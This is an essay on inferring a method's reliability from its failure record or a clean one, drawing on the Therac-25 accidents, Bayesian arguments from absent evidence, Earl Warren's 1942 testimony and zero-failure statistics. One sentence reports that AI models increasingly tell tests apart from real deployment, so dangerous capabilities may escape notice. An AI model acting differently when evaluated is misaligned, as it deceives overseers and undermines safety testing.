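# Judging a method by its recorded failures or by their absence

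## What a failure record contains and what it leaves out

A failure record consists of the failures of a method that people have observed, written down and made available to those judging it. A method here is any technique, system or procedure whose reliability or safety is in question, such as a radiotherapy machine, a surgical technique, an encryption algorithm or a way of testing software. Regulators consult failure records when deciding whether to leave a product on the market, and engineers consult them before reusing a component. A clean record is a failure record with no entries. Choosing between a method with known failures and one with a clean record is hard, because a good method can have a clean record, but so can a bad one whose failures never came to light.

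Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required", but does not specify who sets the requirements. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues judged failure by what a system is for rather than by its written specification, which can itself be wrong. Users may then recognise a failure only from its consequences, and people can disagree about whether one happened. Engineers also differ on how serious a problem must be to count as a failure. Selvik and Isaksen (2016), presenting an international standard for reliability data, list "degraded" failures, which compromise a function without ending it, and "incipient" ones, which are imperfections that might become something worse. An evaluator who counts these will record more failures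 for the same machine than one who doesn't.

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a method fails. Electropedia's examples include a valve that does not open and a program whose timeout comes too early. One mode can produce many failures, so a record with twelve entries may describe anywhere from one to twelve modes.

Calculating a failure rate also requires the exposure, which is the number of trials, hours or uses in which a failure could have occurred. Many records lack it. According to *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a guide to medical device reports from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an entry can give the device's model and age, the date of the event, a narrative, and whether the event was a death, a serious injury or a malfunction. The reports do not show how often people used the device without trouble, which is partly why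 the FDA warns against using them to calculate failure rates or compare rates between devices. By contrast, the standard that Selvik and Isaksen present requires a sufficient number of items, observed for long enough.

### From a failure to an entry

An evaluator reads about a failure only if a situation that triggers it arises, the method fails, someone notices, someone records it as a failure of the method, and the evaluator gets to see that record. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, shows how much can go wrong in this process. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

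The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its machine over two years before the first serious accident there. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray where she wanted "e" for electron, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. She did this so fast that one part of the software switched to the new mode while another kept the settings for the old one, and the software apparently had no check that compared the two. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of flaw dormant because it has no effect until a particular input activates it. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), sent engineers who tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction.

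A trigger can also be missing from tests because the system behaves differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

In Tyler the machine failed, but the staff did not recognize the failure at the time. The prescription for the session was 180 rads, and later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that the beam had overloaded the sensors, which then gave a low reading. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged. Because the machine often paused for harmless reasons, the operator pressed the key to proceed. A physician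 who examined the patient suspected an electric shock, and the staff kept treating people with the machine for the rest of the day. The patient died of complications five months later.

The detection probability is the chance that someone notices a failure when one occurs in a test. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that a system signals from those it does not, and add that the signalling mechanism can fail too. In Tyler, it indicated an underdose when the patient had received an overdose.

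A hospital can document an injury in detail without recording a failure of the machine involved. In December 1985, a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed striped reddening on her hip after treatment with the Therac-25. The staff considered whether the trays that shape the beam were responsible, ruled out chemotherapy, and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. They also wrote to the manufacturer, AECL, which replied that its machine could not have caused the damage. The hospital eventually put the injury down to "cause unknown".

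An evaluator may also not be told about failures that are already known. After the March accident, the Tyler physicist asked AECL, by his account, whether anyone had reported other overexposures, and its staff said they knew of none. As far as he could find out in early April, the Therac-25 had no reported overexposures anywhere else. Leveson and Turner find AECL's answer odd, since the company was surely aware of at least the Yakima case and an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed a second man, who died on 1 May.

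A person can miss recorded failures even when no one has given a wrong answer. The FDA's searchable database holds only the last ten years of reports, so a person who does not know to open the separate archive files will find nothing older.

*About FoodNet*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses a pyramid to show how cases of food-borne infection go unrecorded. At the bottom are people exposed to an organism. Some of them fall ill, some of the ill see a doctor, and some of those give a specimen. Laboratories test some of the specimens for the right organism and find it in some of them, and these confirmed cases are then reported to a health department. The CDC surveys laboratories, doctors and the general population to learn how many cases are lost along the way, and uses the results to estimate how many people fell ill. An evaluator without comparable surveys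 sees only the failures that were recorded.

### Two methods and two intuitions

Suppose that method A has 12 recorded failures in 100,000 trials and method B has none in 200. Some people will say that B is safer because A is known to fail, while others will prefer A because B has hardly been tested.

The first group overlooks how much more A has been tested. A's recorded failure rate is 0.012 per cent, so if its testers had stopped after 200 trials, as B's did, A would have had about a 98 per cent chance of a clean record too. The second group is right that B is hardly tested, but the lack of testing doesn't show how reliable B is. B may be much better than A, or it may be more than a hundred times worse, since a true failure rate of about 1.5 per cent is still compatible with 200 clean trials.

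Both groups also treat the counts as if every failure had been recorded. The table uses invented numbers to show how little can be learned from a clean record about the chain behind it. Suppose that a triggering situation comes up in one real use in ten. B fails in 0.12 per cent of those situations if it is as reliable as A, and in 12 per cent if it is a hundred times worse. Multiplying the percentages along a row gives the chance that one trial leaves an entry, and the last column gives the chance that 200 independent trials leave none.

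| What is true of B | Trigger arises in a trial | B fails when triggered | Someone notices | Someone writes it down | Evaluator sees it | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reliable as A | 10% | 0.12% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 times worse, trigger rare in tests | 0.1% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 times worse, failures hard to notice | 10% | 12% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
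| 100 times worse, failures seldom written down | 10% | 12% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 times worse, reports seldom released | 10% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 98% |
| 100 times worse, every link intact | 10% | 12% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9% |

The evaluator cannot tell the rows with 98 per cent apart from the record alone, because it is empty in nearly every case. The evaluator also needs information about the links: what situations the testers tried, what their instruments could register, who had a reason to file a report and who could read it. A's record depends on such links too, so its 12 entries are a minimum. If half of A's failures went unreported, A failed about 24 times.

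### How far a record should move an opinion

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Take two rival hypotheses about a method, H₁ and H₂, and some evidence E, such as a clean record. The probability of H₁ after the evidence is P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) / P(E), where P(E | H₁) stands for the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true. The same holds for H₂. Dividing one expression by the other removes P(E) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

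P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The left side is the posterior odds, how strongly the evaluator should favour H₁ over H₂ after seeing the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the same comparison before seeing the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the evidence is under H₁ than under H₂.

Let H₁ be that B is as reliable as A, and H₂ that B is a hundred times worse. Suppose that of five earlier methods like B, one turned out as reliable as A and four turned out far worse. The evaluator therefore starts with odds of 1 to 4 for H₁, a probability of 20 per cent. B's 200 trials are then clean, and the evaluator has reason to think every link in the chain was intact. A clean record had a probability of 0.976 under H₁ and 0.089 under H₂, so the likelihood ratio is about 11. The posterior odds are 11/4,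 or roughly 2.7 to 1 in B's favour, which raises the probability of H₁ from 20 to about 73 per cent.

This large change from 200 trials depends entirely on the chain. If the evaluator learns that the testers hardly ever produced the triggering situation, as in the table's second row, the clean record was equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

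How much a clean record changes the odds also depends on the competing hypothesis. Someone choosing between A and B may care less about whether B is terrible than about whether it is better than A. A run of 200 clean trials is certain if B never fails and has a probability of 98 per cent if B fails as often as A, so the likelihood ratio is 1.02. The same record that is strong evidence that B is not very bad is therefore almost no evidence that B is better than A.

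### How often, how badly, and how well anyone knows

How often a method fails, how badly it fails, and how well anyone knows either of these are separate questions. The discussion so far has treated all failures alike.

The older Therac-20 had the same software error that caused the Tyler accidents. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Frank Borger, the physicist there, eventually found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the bug and blew the fuses. Independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was harmed. Counting incidents could easily have made the Therac-20 look like the worse machine. Leveson points out that the Therac-25 software worked tens of thousands of times before it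 overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook that reliability for safety.

Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more serious than is acceptable. They call a failure minor if its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater. A count of failures does not show whether A's 12 failures were all blown fuses, or whether the failure that B has not yet had could be a lethal dose.

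A precise estimate of how often a machine will fail can also hide how little evidence supports it. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. The analysis left out residual software errors, and Leveson reports that it gave no justification for the number. In September 1985, again with almost nothing to support the figure, the company told users that modifications had improved the hazard rate by at least five orders of magnitude. The Yakima physicist later cited that claim as a reason the hospital had not suspected the machine.

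A's 100,000 trials determine its failure rate to within roughly a factor of two, provided the record is complete and the trials resemble real use. B's 200 trials barely narrow down its rate. The evaluator would have to read the recorded failures to learn how much harm either method does when it fails, and B has none.

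## When the absence of recorded failures is evidence of reliability

Someone who trusts a method because of its clean record is usually relying on an argument like this one:

1. If the method were unreliable, people would probably have recorded some failures.
2. Nobody has recorded any.
3. So the method is probably reliable.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, credits the philosopher Douglas Walton with a version of the argument that leaves out "probably". That version is logically valid, because if an unreliable method were certain to leave an entry and there is no entry, the method can't be unreliable. But evaluators can rarely be that certain, and if an unreliable method would only probably leave an entry, the conclusion no longer follows. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 new methods are reliable, reliable ones always have clean records, and each unreliable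 one has a 90 per cent chance of a recorded failure. About 99 of the 990 unreliable methods will also have clean records, so a method with a clean record has only about a 9 per cent chance of being reliable. The argument works only if the method had a reasonable chance of being reliable before anyone looked at its record.

The first premise is most plausible where failures would leave traces that are hard to miss. People often answer such arguments with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". It goes back at least to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard attributed it to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Sheppard was arguing that an ice sheet could have carried foreign rocks to England even if it had left no ridge of debris at its edge. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence that the sea had never covered the land to the height some geologists supposed,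 because it would have left traces all over the country.

The second premise can be false without the evaluator knowing it, as happened when the physicist in Tyler asked AECL about other overdoses.

### Why a clean record must count for something

If a recorded failure would lower an evaluator's confidence in a method, then a clean record must raise it. Let R mean that the method is reliable, and E that its record contains at least one failure. The proof takes two lines:

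P(R) = P(R | E) × P(E) + P(R | no E) × P(no E)

If P(R | E) < P(R), then P(R | no E) > P(R).

In the first line, the evaluator's present confidence is a weighted average of what it would be after each possible result. So if one result would lower that confidence, the other would raise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, gives this argument in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, from Read the Sequences. It assumes only that the evaluator thought both results were possible.

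Rearranging the first line gives the size of the gain:

P(R | no E) − P(R) = [P(E) / P(no E)] × [P(R) − P(R | E)]

A clean record raises confidence in a method by the amount a recorded failure would have lowered it, multiplied by the odds of a recorded failure. Suppose an evaluator is 50 per cent confident in a method and would drop to 10 per cent after a recorded failure. If the chance of a recorded failure was 40 per cent, a clean record raises confidence to about 77 per cent. If the chance was one in a thousand, confidence rises only to 50.04 per cent. More testing makes a bad method more likely to have a recorded failure, so a clean record after more testing is stronger evidence of reliability.

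Stephens reaches the same result by comparing likelihoods. For a method, his hypothesis H would be that it has a serious flaw, and E would again be a recorded failure. He assumes that the evaluator is not already certain of H and takes into account everything else they know. He also assumes that E is what he calls genuine evidence, meaning that a recorded failure is more probable if the method has the flaw than if it does not (P(E | H) > P(E | not H)). A clean record is then more probable without the flaw than with it, so it lowers the probability of H.

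Stephens shows why the last assumption matters by imagining a cabin in the snow. Normally, the lack of bear tracks around it is evidence that no bear has come by. But if a friend staying with him covers up any tracks that appear, the snow will be smooth whether or not a bear came, so the lack of tracks is no longer evidence. Similarly, if a technician deletes a machine's error log every night, the lack of recorded failures from previous days is not evidence that the machine is reliable.

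Stephens adds that his proof does not show how much a clean record should raise confidence, and that other evidence may outweigh such a record. A clean record also does not logically rule out a flaw, which may be all that some people mean by the slogan.

### Nobody looked, or someone looked and found nothing

A lack of recorded failures isn't evidence of reliability if nobody has looked for failures. Stephens gives the example of a drug whose harmful side effects nobody has looked for. The chance of observing a side effect is then close to zero whether or not the drug is harmful, so the lack of observed side effects doesn't meet his condition for genuine evidence. It doesn't justify even a tentative conclusion that the drug is safe.

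Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, separates the cases using the example of an expedition that sets out to find a fossil. There may be no news because the expedition hasn't returned. Its truck may have broken down before it reached the site. Or the team may have finished its planned digging and found no fossil. Only the last outcome bears on whether the animal existed. For a method, the corresponding outcomes are a trial with no report yet, an abandoned trial, and a completed trial without failures.

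Even a completed search may have had little or no chance of finding a failure, as when AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine in Tyler. The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed such cases with the law of likelihood. Under this law, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. Because the law ignores prior probabilities, it does not determine what to believe overall.

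One of Sober's examples is a fishing net with holes that let every small fish escape. Someone pulls up a net full of large fish and wonders whether all the fish in the lake are large or only half of them. If the net was sure to fill up under either hypothesis, it was also sure to contain only large fish. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it would still be 1 after a thousand more catches with the same net. Similarly, repeating a test that cannot register a certain kind of failure adds nothing to what the evaluator knows about that kind of failure.

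Sober also discussed a prisoner who finds himself alive after all the marksmen in a firing squad have fired at him. The prisoner would naturally conclude that they meant to miss. Sober at first denied that he could infer this from his survival, because he would have observed nothing if the shots had killed him. His survival would then be like the large fish in the net. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that this view would rule out plainly correct inferences and that it rests on a confusion about what to treat as background knowledge. Sober later changed his mind. Before the shots, the prisoner knows that he is alive but not whether he will stay alive. Relative to that knowledge, survival is far more probable if the marksmen mean to miss. It is equally probable whether they mean to hit or miss only if he adds his survival to the background, and then he is assuming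 the observation he wants to use as evidence.

An absence of reported failures can mislead when failures kill the people who would have reported them. A pilot who has flown an aircraft 2,000 times can count those flights as evidence that it is safe, since any of them could have ended in a crash. But an evaluator who interviews only living pilots can't hear about fatal crashes from the pilots who died in them, however dangerous the aircraft is. The evaluator has to choose the pilots before they fly or find out how many died.

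### Whether evaluators can agree on how much it counts

The two-line proof shows that the slogan is false when read literally, so Sober took it to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. His main example was the search for fossils of a form intermediate between two living species. Such a fossil would support the view that the species share an ancestor. To simplify, suppose that common ancestry guarantees that the intermediate form existed, that separate ancestry rules it out, and that an expedition has a one in a thousand chance of finding a fossil if the form existed. Finding a fossil would then prove common ancestry, but finding none is only 1.001 times as probable under separate ancestry as under common ancestry, so it is very weak evidence of separate ancestry.

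Strevens objects that on this reading, the statisticians who print the slogan on T-shirts are saying something they know to be false. He suggests that they mean absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence. By objective evidence he means evidence whose strength different scientists can agree on. Everyone agrees that an expedition will find no fossil of a form that never existed. But the chance of finding nothing although the form did exist depends on how the animals lived, how often their remains turned to stone and whether any ended up where people dig. The chance of a find, given hypothesis h, is an average over such assumptions a₁, a₂ and so on:

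P(e | h) = P(e | h, a₁) × P(a₁) + P(e | h, a₂) × P(a₂) + …

Two scientists who assign different probabilities to the assumptions will disagree about how much finding nothing shows. Two evaluators can disagree about a clean failure record in the same way, even if both reason correctly from their assumptions. Suppose that a flawed method has a 95 per cent chance of producing a recorded failure if its testers could recognise its failures, and no chance if they could not. For an evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that they could, a clean record favours a sound method over a flawed one by a factor of about 7. For an evaluator who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that they could, the factor is about 1.1.

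Strevens considers the objection that these assumptions affect the chance of finding a fossil just as much as the chance of finding none, so fossils could never be objective evidence either. He answers that no fossil could be found if the form had never existed, so once one is found, everyone must accept that the form existed, however unlikely they thought a find was. In the same way, one confirmed overdose refutes the claim that a machine cannot overdose anyone, but not the claim that it does so less than once in a million treatments.

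Strevens points out that the disputed factors may cancel when each hypothesis allows some chance of a find. The same is true of failure rates. Suppose a bad method fails in 12 per cent of trials and a good one in 0.12 per cent, and people are equally likely to record a failure of either. A recorded failure is then 100 times as probable from the bad method, whether people record every failure or only one in a hundred. A trial without an entry favours the good method by a factor of about 1.14 if they record every failure, but only about 1.001 if they record one in a hundred. So evaluators who disagree about the reporting rate can agree on how strongly a recorded failure counts as evidence while disagreeing about a trial without an entry.

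Strevens's reading implies that fruitless searching is never scientific evidence that something doesn't exist, unless the searchers covered the whole space. He admits that this is extreme, and says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it. In practice, evaluators can often measure what they disagree about, through surveys like the CDC's or by planting known failures and counting how many the testers catch. If the testers catch 95 of 100 planted failures that resemble the real ones, the second evaluator can hardly keep believing that they were blind to such failures. Strevens's objection is therefore strongest against records that lack such a measurement.

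Weak evidence of this sort also has a practical use. Brewer argues in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that geologists who infer something from missing traces give others a framework for examining the assumptions behind the inference. For example, some geologists conclude that the present episode of plate tectonics began no earlier than about a billion years ago, because certain rocks are missing from before then. Their opponents must then explain why the rocks are missing, for instance by erosion, and both sides can test the explanation. An evaluator can similarly ask a method's defenders and critics to explain its clean record. But this only justifies investigating the method, and doesn't make it any more trustworthy in the meantime.

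### How people judge arguments from silence

Since John Locke, logic textbooks have treated the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) argue that its strength depends on the probabilities involved, not on its logical form. They contrast a bad argument, "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", with one that can be good, "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects".

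For a drug test, let n be the sensitivity, which is the chance that the test shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. Let l be the selectivity, the chance that it shows none if the drug is not toxic, and let h be the prior probability that the drug is toxic. After a test with no toxic effect, the probability that the drug is not toxic is

P(not toxic | no effect) = l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

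If a drug is as likely to be toxic as harmless, and a test has a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, a test without toxic effects leaves the drug with a 69 per cent chance of being harmless. A test that showed a toxic effect would leave it with an 86 per cent chance of being toxic, so here the positive finding is the stronger evidence. If the sensitivity is only 20 per cent, a test without toxic effects raises the chance that the drug is harmless only from 50 to 53 per cent. Hahn and colleagues think that arguments for ghosts are similarly weak because we doubt that our tests could detect a ghost and we thought ghosts improbable to begin with. Some philosophers object instead that the person arguing for ghosts is unfairly shifting the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this objection assumes the argument is weak without explaining why.

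They also tested whether people's judgements follow the same pattern. In the first experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on four topics, such as privatising public transport. The researchers varied whether the conclusion was positive or negative, how reliable the source was and how convinced the listener had been beforehand. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, while a stronger prior conviction raised the average from 4.32 to 4.47. The source's reliability had a much larger effect, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones. All three effects were statistically significant. But arguing that privatisation is *not* beneficial differs from arguing from a lack of reports, so this experiment is only loosely relevant to how people judge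 clean records.

The second experiment, on what Hahn and colleagues call epistemic closure, comes closer. Epistemic closure is the degree to which a source contains everything relevant. A railway timetable is supposed to list every stop, so if it doesn't list Hatfield for a train, readers can infer that the train doesn't stop there. Closure can also be partial. If a colleague hasn't said that he will miss the staff picnic, that is much stronger evidence that he will come when everyone else has answered the invitation than when nobody has.

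The 72 participants, all undergraduates, judged arguments about a train timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. For each topic, each participant saw one of four versions, in which the source said that something was the case, said that it was not, failed to say that it was, or failed to say that it was not. Arguments from what a source failed to say were always less convincing than a direct positive statement, but they still had some force, which depended on the topic. Participants gave an average rating of 6.16 to the conclusion that a book was on the shelf when the library catalogue did not say it was absent, but only 4.0 to the conclusion that a book was missing when the catalogue did not say it was there.

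This fits the idea that people consider how complete a source is. But the four topics also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that completeness caused the differences in ratings. The ratings also measure what participants found convincing, which may not be what should have convinced them. The useful part for an evaluator is the question of closure, which is whether the people who keep the failure record would have included a failure if one had occurred.

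### Earl Warren's testimony

People can also interpret an absence of incidents as a threat. In February 1942, less than three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, a US House committee held hearings in San Francisco about enemy aliens and people of Japanese descent on the Pacific coast. *National Defense Migration*, the published record of the hearings, includes testimony given on 21 February by Earl Warren, California's attorney general. He acknowledged that the state had seen no sabotage since the war began and called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". It convinced him that the enemy had timed the sabotage for a later date. When the chairman suggested that the plotters "would be fools to tip their hands now", Warren agreed, saying that sporadic sabotage would have alerted the authorities and made a larger operation impossible. The government later interned Japanese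 Americans.

Warren's reasoning is harder to fault than it may look, because disciplined plotters would have stayed quiet. The table distinguishes three hypotheses using invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of no sabotage so far | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plot | 90% | 100% | 94.2% |
| A plot to strike at once | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| A plot timed for later | 5% | 100% | 5.2% |

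The silence makes a delayed plot slightly more probable than it was, and ten times more probable relative to an immediate one. Someone who already assumes there is a plot should therefore become much surer that it is a delayed one. Warren assumed there was one, and told the committee that anyone who thought the enemy had planned no sabotage was living in a fool's paradise. But the silence also lowers the probability that there was any plot at all, from 10 to about 5.8 per cent.

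Yudkowsky, who takes the example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, argues in Read the Sequences that an absence of sabotage is always more probable without a plot than with one. That is nearly right, but the absence can be more probable with a plot, and so be evidence for one, only if some sabotage was to be expected anyway and the plotters would have prevented it. Suppose that without a plot there was a 30 per cent chance that some individual would have committed sabotage by then, and that an organised network would have cut this to 5 per cent by restraining its members. The absence of sabotage then has a probability of 95 per cent with a plot and 70 per cent without one, which favours the plot by a factor of about 1.4. Warren made part of this argument in his written statement when he claimed that Japanese organisations largely controlled what individuals did, but he offered no evidence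 that isolated sabotage was otherwise to be expected.

A failure record can be suspiciously clean. Suppose hospitals normally file about five reports of minor faults a month for each machine of a certain type. If the reports arrive independently, a normal machine has about a 0.7 per cent chance of a month without any while people are still reporting its faults. If someone has stopped the reports, an empty month is certain. An empty month is therefore strong evidence that reporting has stopped. It is evidence against the machine itself only if people are more likely to stop reporting when a machine is bad, for example because its supplier has something to hide.

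Anyone who treats an absence of incidents as a bad sign has to treat an incident as a good sign. In the example of the network that restrains its members, an isolated act of sabotage would be six times as probable without a plot as with one, so it would be evidence against a plot. Warren seems unlikely to have told the committee that. He also could not have counted both sabotage and its absence as evidence of a plot, because his confidence before seeing either was an average of what it would be after each, and an average cannot be lower than both of the numbers being averaged.

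Warren came close to this mistake when he discussed informants. He had asked about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever given them information about subversive activities or disloyalty, and all said no. Warren found this almost unbelievable, because German and Italian residents did come forward, and he seems to have taken it as a reason for suspicion. But reports of subversion would have been evidence of a plot too, and one would expect no reports from people who knew of nothing to report. The president had also put the FBI in charge of investigating subversion, so anyone who did know something may have gone there instead.

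## How much a run without failures shows

Suppose B's 200 trials were independent and resembled real use, and the testers would have caught and recorded any failure. The evaluator can then work out how high B's failure rate could plausibly be, but can't conclude that B never fails.

If a method fails with probability p in each trial, it gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

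(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand called the result the "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), an article for doctors. The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which hardly differs from the rule unless n is very small. For 20 trials, the rule gives 15 per cent and the exact formula gives 14. For B, both give about 1.5 per cent.

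The 95 per cent means that an evaluator who calculates such bounds for many methods will get a bound at or above the true failure rate at least 95 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that B's own failure rate is below 1.5 per cent, which depends on what the evaluator believed about B beforehand.

Short records without failures give upper bounds on risk that few people would find reassuring. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that puts low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds because it has too few monitored ones. Nothing has gone wrong in six months and 100 patients, but the upper bound is still 3 per cent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood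 vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life, yet the upper bounds ranged from 0.4 to 12 per cent. One of the teams had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rest on a single series.

The same reasoning works for a record that contains failures. A's upper bound is the failure rate at which 12 or fewer failures in 100,000 trials would have a probability of 5 per cent, which is about 0.019 per cent. B would need about 15,400 trials without a failure to reach the same bound. Even if B's true failure rate were 0.012 per cent, the same as A's recorded rate, it would have only a 16 per cent chance of completing that many trials without a failure.

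To show with confidence c that a failure rate is no higher than p, the required number of clean trials is n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p). *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to plan tests of software that estimates whether a shopper is under age. Bounding the failure rate at 5, 0.5 and 0.2 per cent took about 60, 600 and 1,500 test cases. The paper calls the formula a rule of thumb because it assumes that every case is equally likely to cause a failure, whereas software will more easily mistake a 17-year-old for an adult than a 12-year-old. Unequal chances alone don't invalidate the bound on the average failure rate across the test cases, because the chance of a clean run, (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …, is never greater than (1 − average p)ⁿ. The bound is misleading if real shoppers are harder to judge than those in the test.

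### Why B may still be better

B's upper bound is more than 70 times A's, mostly because B has had so few trials. To calculate the probability that B is the better method, the evaluator needs a prior for each method's failure rate, which is a distribution showing how probable each possible rate was before the trials.

Beta distributions are convenient priors for the failure rate. A Beta(a, b) prior has about the same effect as having already seen a failures and b successes, and the evaluator updates it by adding the new failures to a and the new successes to b. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates between 0 and 100 per cent as equally probable. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also common and puts more weight near 0 and 100 per cent. Statisticians call both noninformative because they are meant to have little influence on the result compared with the data.

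With uniform priors for both methods, B's distribution after the trials is Beta(1, 201) and A's is Beta(13, 99,989). The chance that B's rate is above any particular value p is then (1 − p)²⁰¹. Averaging this over the values that A's rate might have gives

P(B fails less often than A) ≈ 1 − (1 + 201/100,000)⁻¹³ ≈ 2.6 per cent

With Jeffreys priors, a numerical calculation gives about 17.5 per cent. The table adds two priors of the same family that put more weight near 0 and 100 per cent. B's failure rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the value in the middle column.

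| Prior for both methods | 95 per cent limit for B | Chance that B fails less often than A |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 1.48% | 2.6% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 0.95% | 17.5% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.29% | 72% |
| Beta(0, 0) | 0% | 100% |

The last row, Beta(0, 0), is a limiting case. It isn't a proper probability distribution, but some statisticians use it as a noninformative prior. An evaluator who starts with it becomes certain, after a run without failures, that B never fails.

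Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that the choice between such priors often makes little difference but matters a great deal when the count is zero. B's 200 trials without a failure hardly distinguish one very low failure rate from another, so the evaluator's view of how probable such rates are comes almost entirely from the prior.

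Winkler and colleagues also object that noninformative priors rarely describe what anyone believes. The priors in the first three rows each put half their probability on failure rates above 50 per cent. Under the uniform prior, B had about a 0.013 per cent chance of being better than A before its first trial. The trials raised that chance about 200-fold, but hardly anyone would accept such a low starting chance for a method worth considering.

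Winkler and colleagues propose instead using a prior that states what is actually known. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a contrast agent used in radiology causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent for the new agent, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues imagine someone who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95 per cent sure that it is less than five times as risky. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits these judgements. After the 167 patients, the probability that the next patient has a reaction is 0.022 per cent, and there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 0.11 per cent. Both figures are below the old agent's 0.15 per cent, so the new agent now looks safer.

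However, most of that conclusion was already in the prior. The prior is concentrated near zero and has a long tail, so it gives the new agent an 89 per cent chance of being safer before anyone has received it, even though the prior's average equals the old agent's risk. The data from the 167 patients raise this only to 96 per cent. A sceptic could reasonably reject the prior, but it is at least stated openly.

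Smith, Winkler and Fryback became interested in the problem after Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about one child in 250,000. She was the first to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had the disorder. But in *The First Positive* (2000), they calculated that a false-positive rate of just 1 in 13,000 would lower the probability that she had it to 4.9 per cent.

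Using the rule of three as a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate gives Casey less than a 2 per cent chance of having the disorder. Assuming a higher false-positive rate makes illness seem less likely, so it may be the less cautious choice. The researchers instead chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, based on what they and medical experts knew about the test. This gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3 per cent chance that Casey was ill. They argue that an evaluator should report the whole distribution and take from it whatever the decision requires. For example, the chance that B fails in its next trial is the average of the distribution. Under the uniform prior this is about 0.5 per cent, a third of the upper bound.

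### Failures too rare to test for

Showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, so showing that it is ten times lower takes ten times as many. For some methods, that is more trials than anyone can run.

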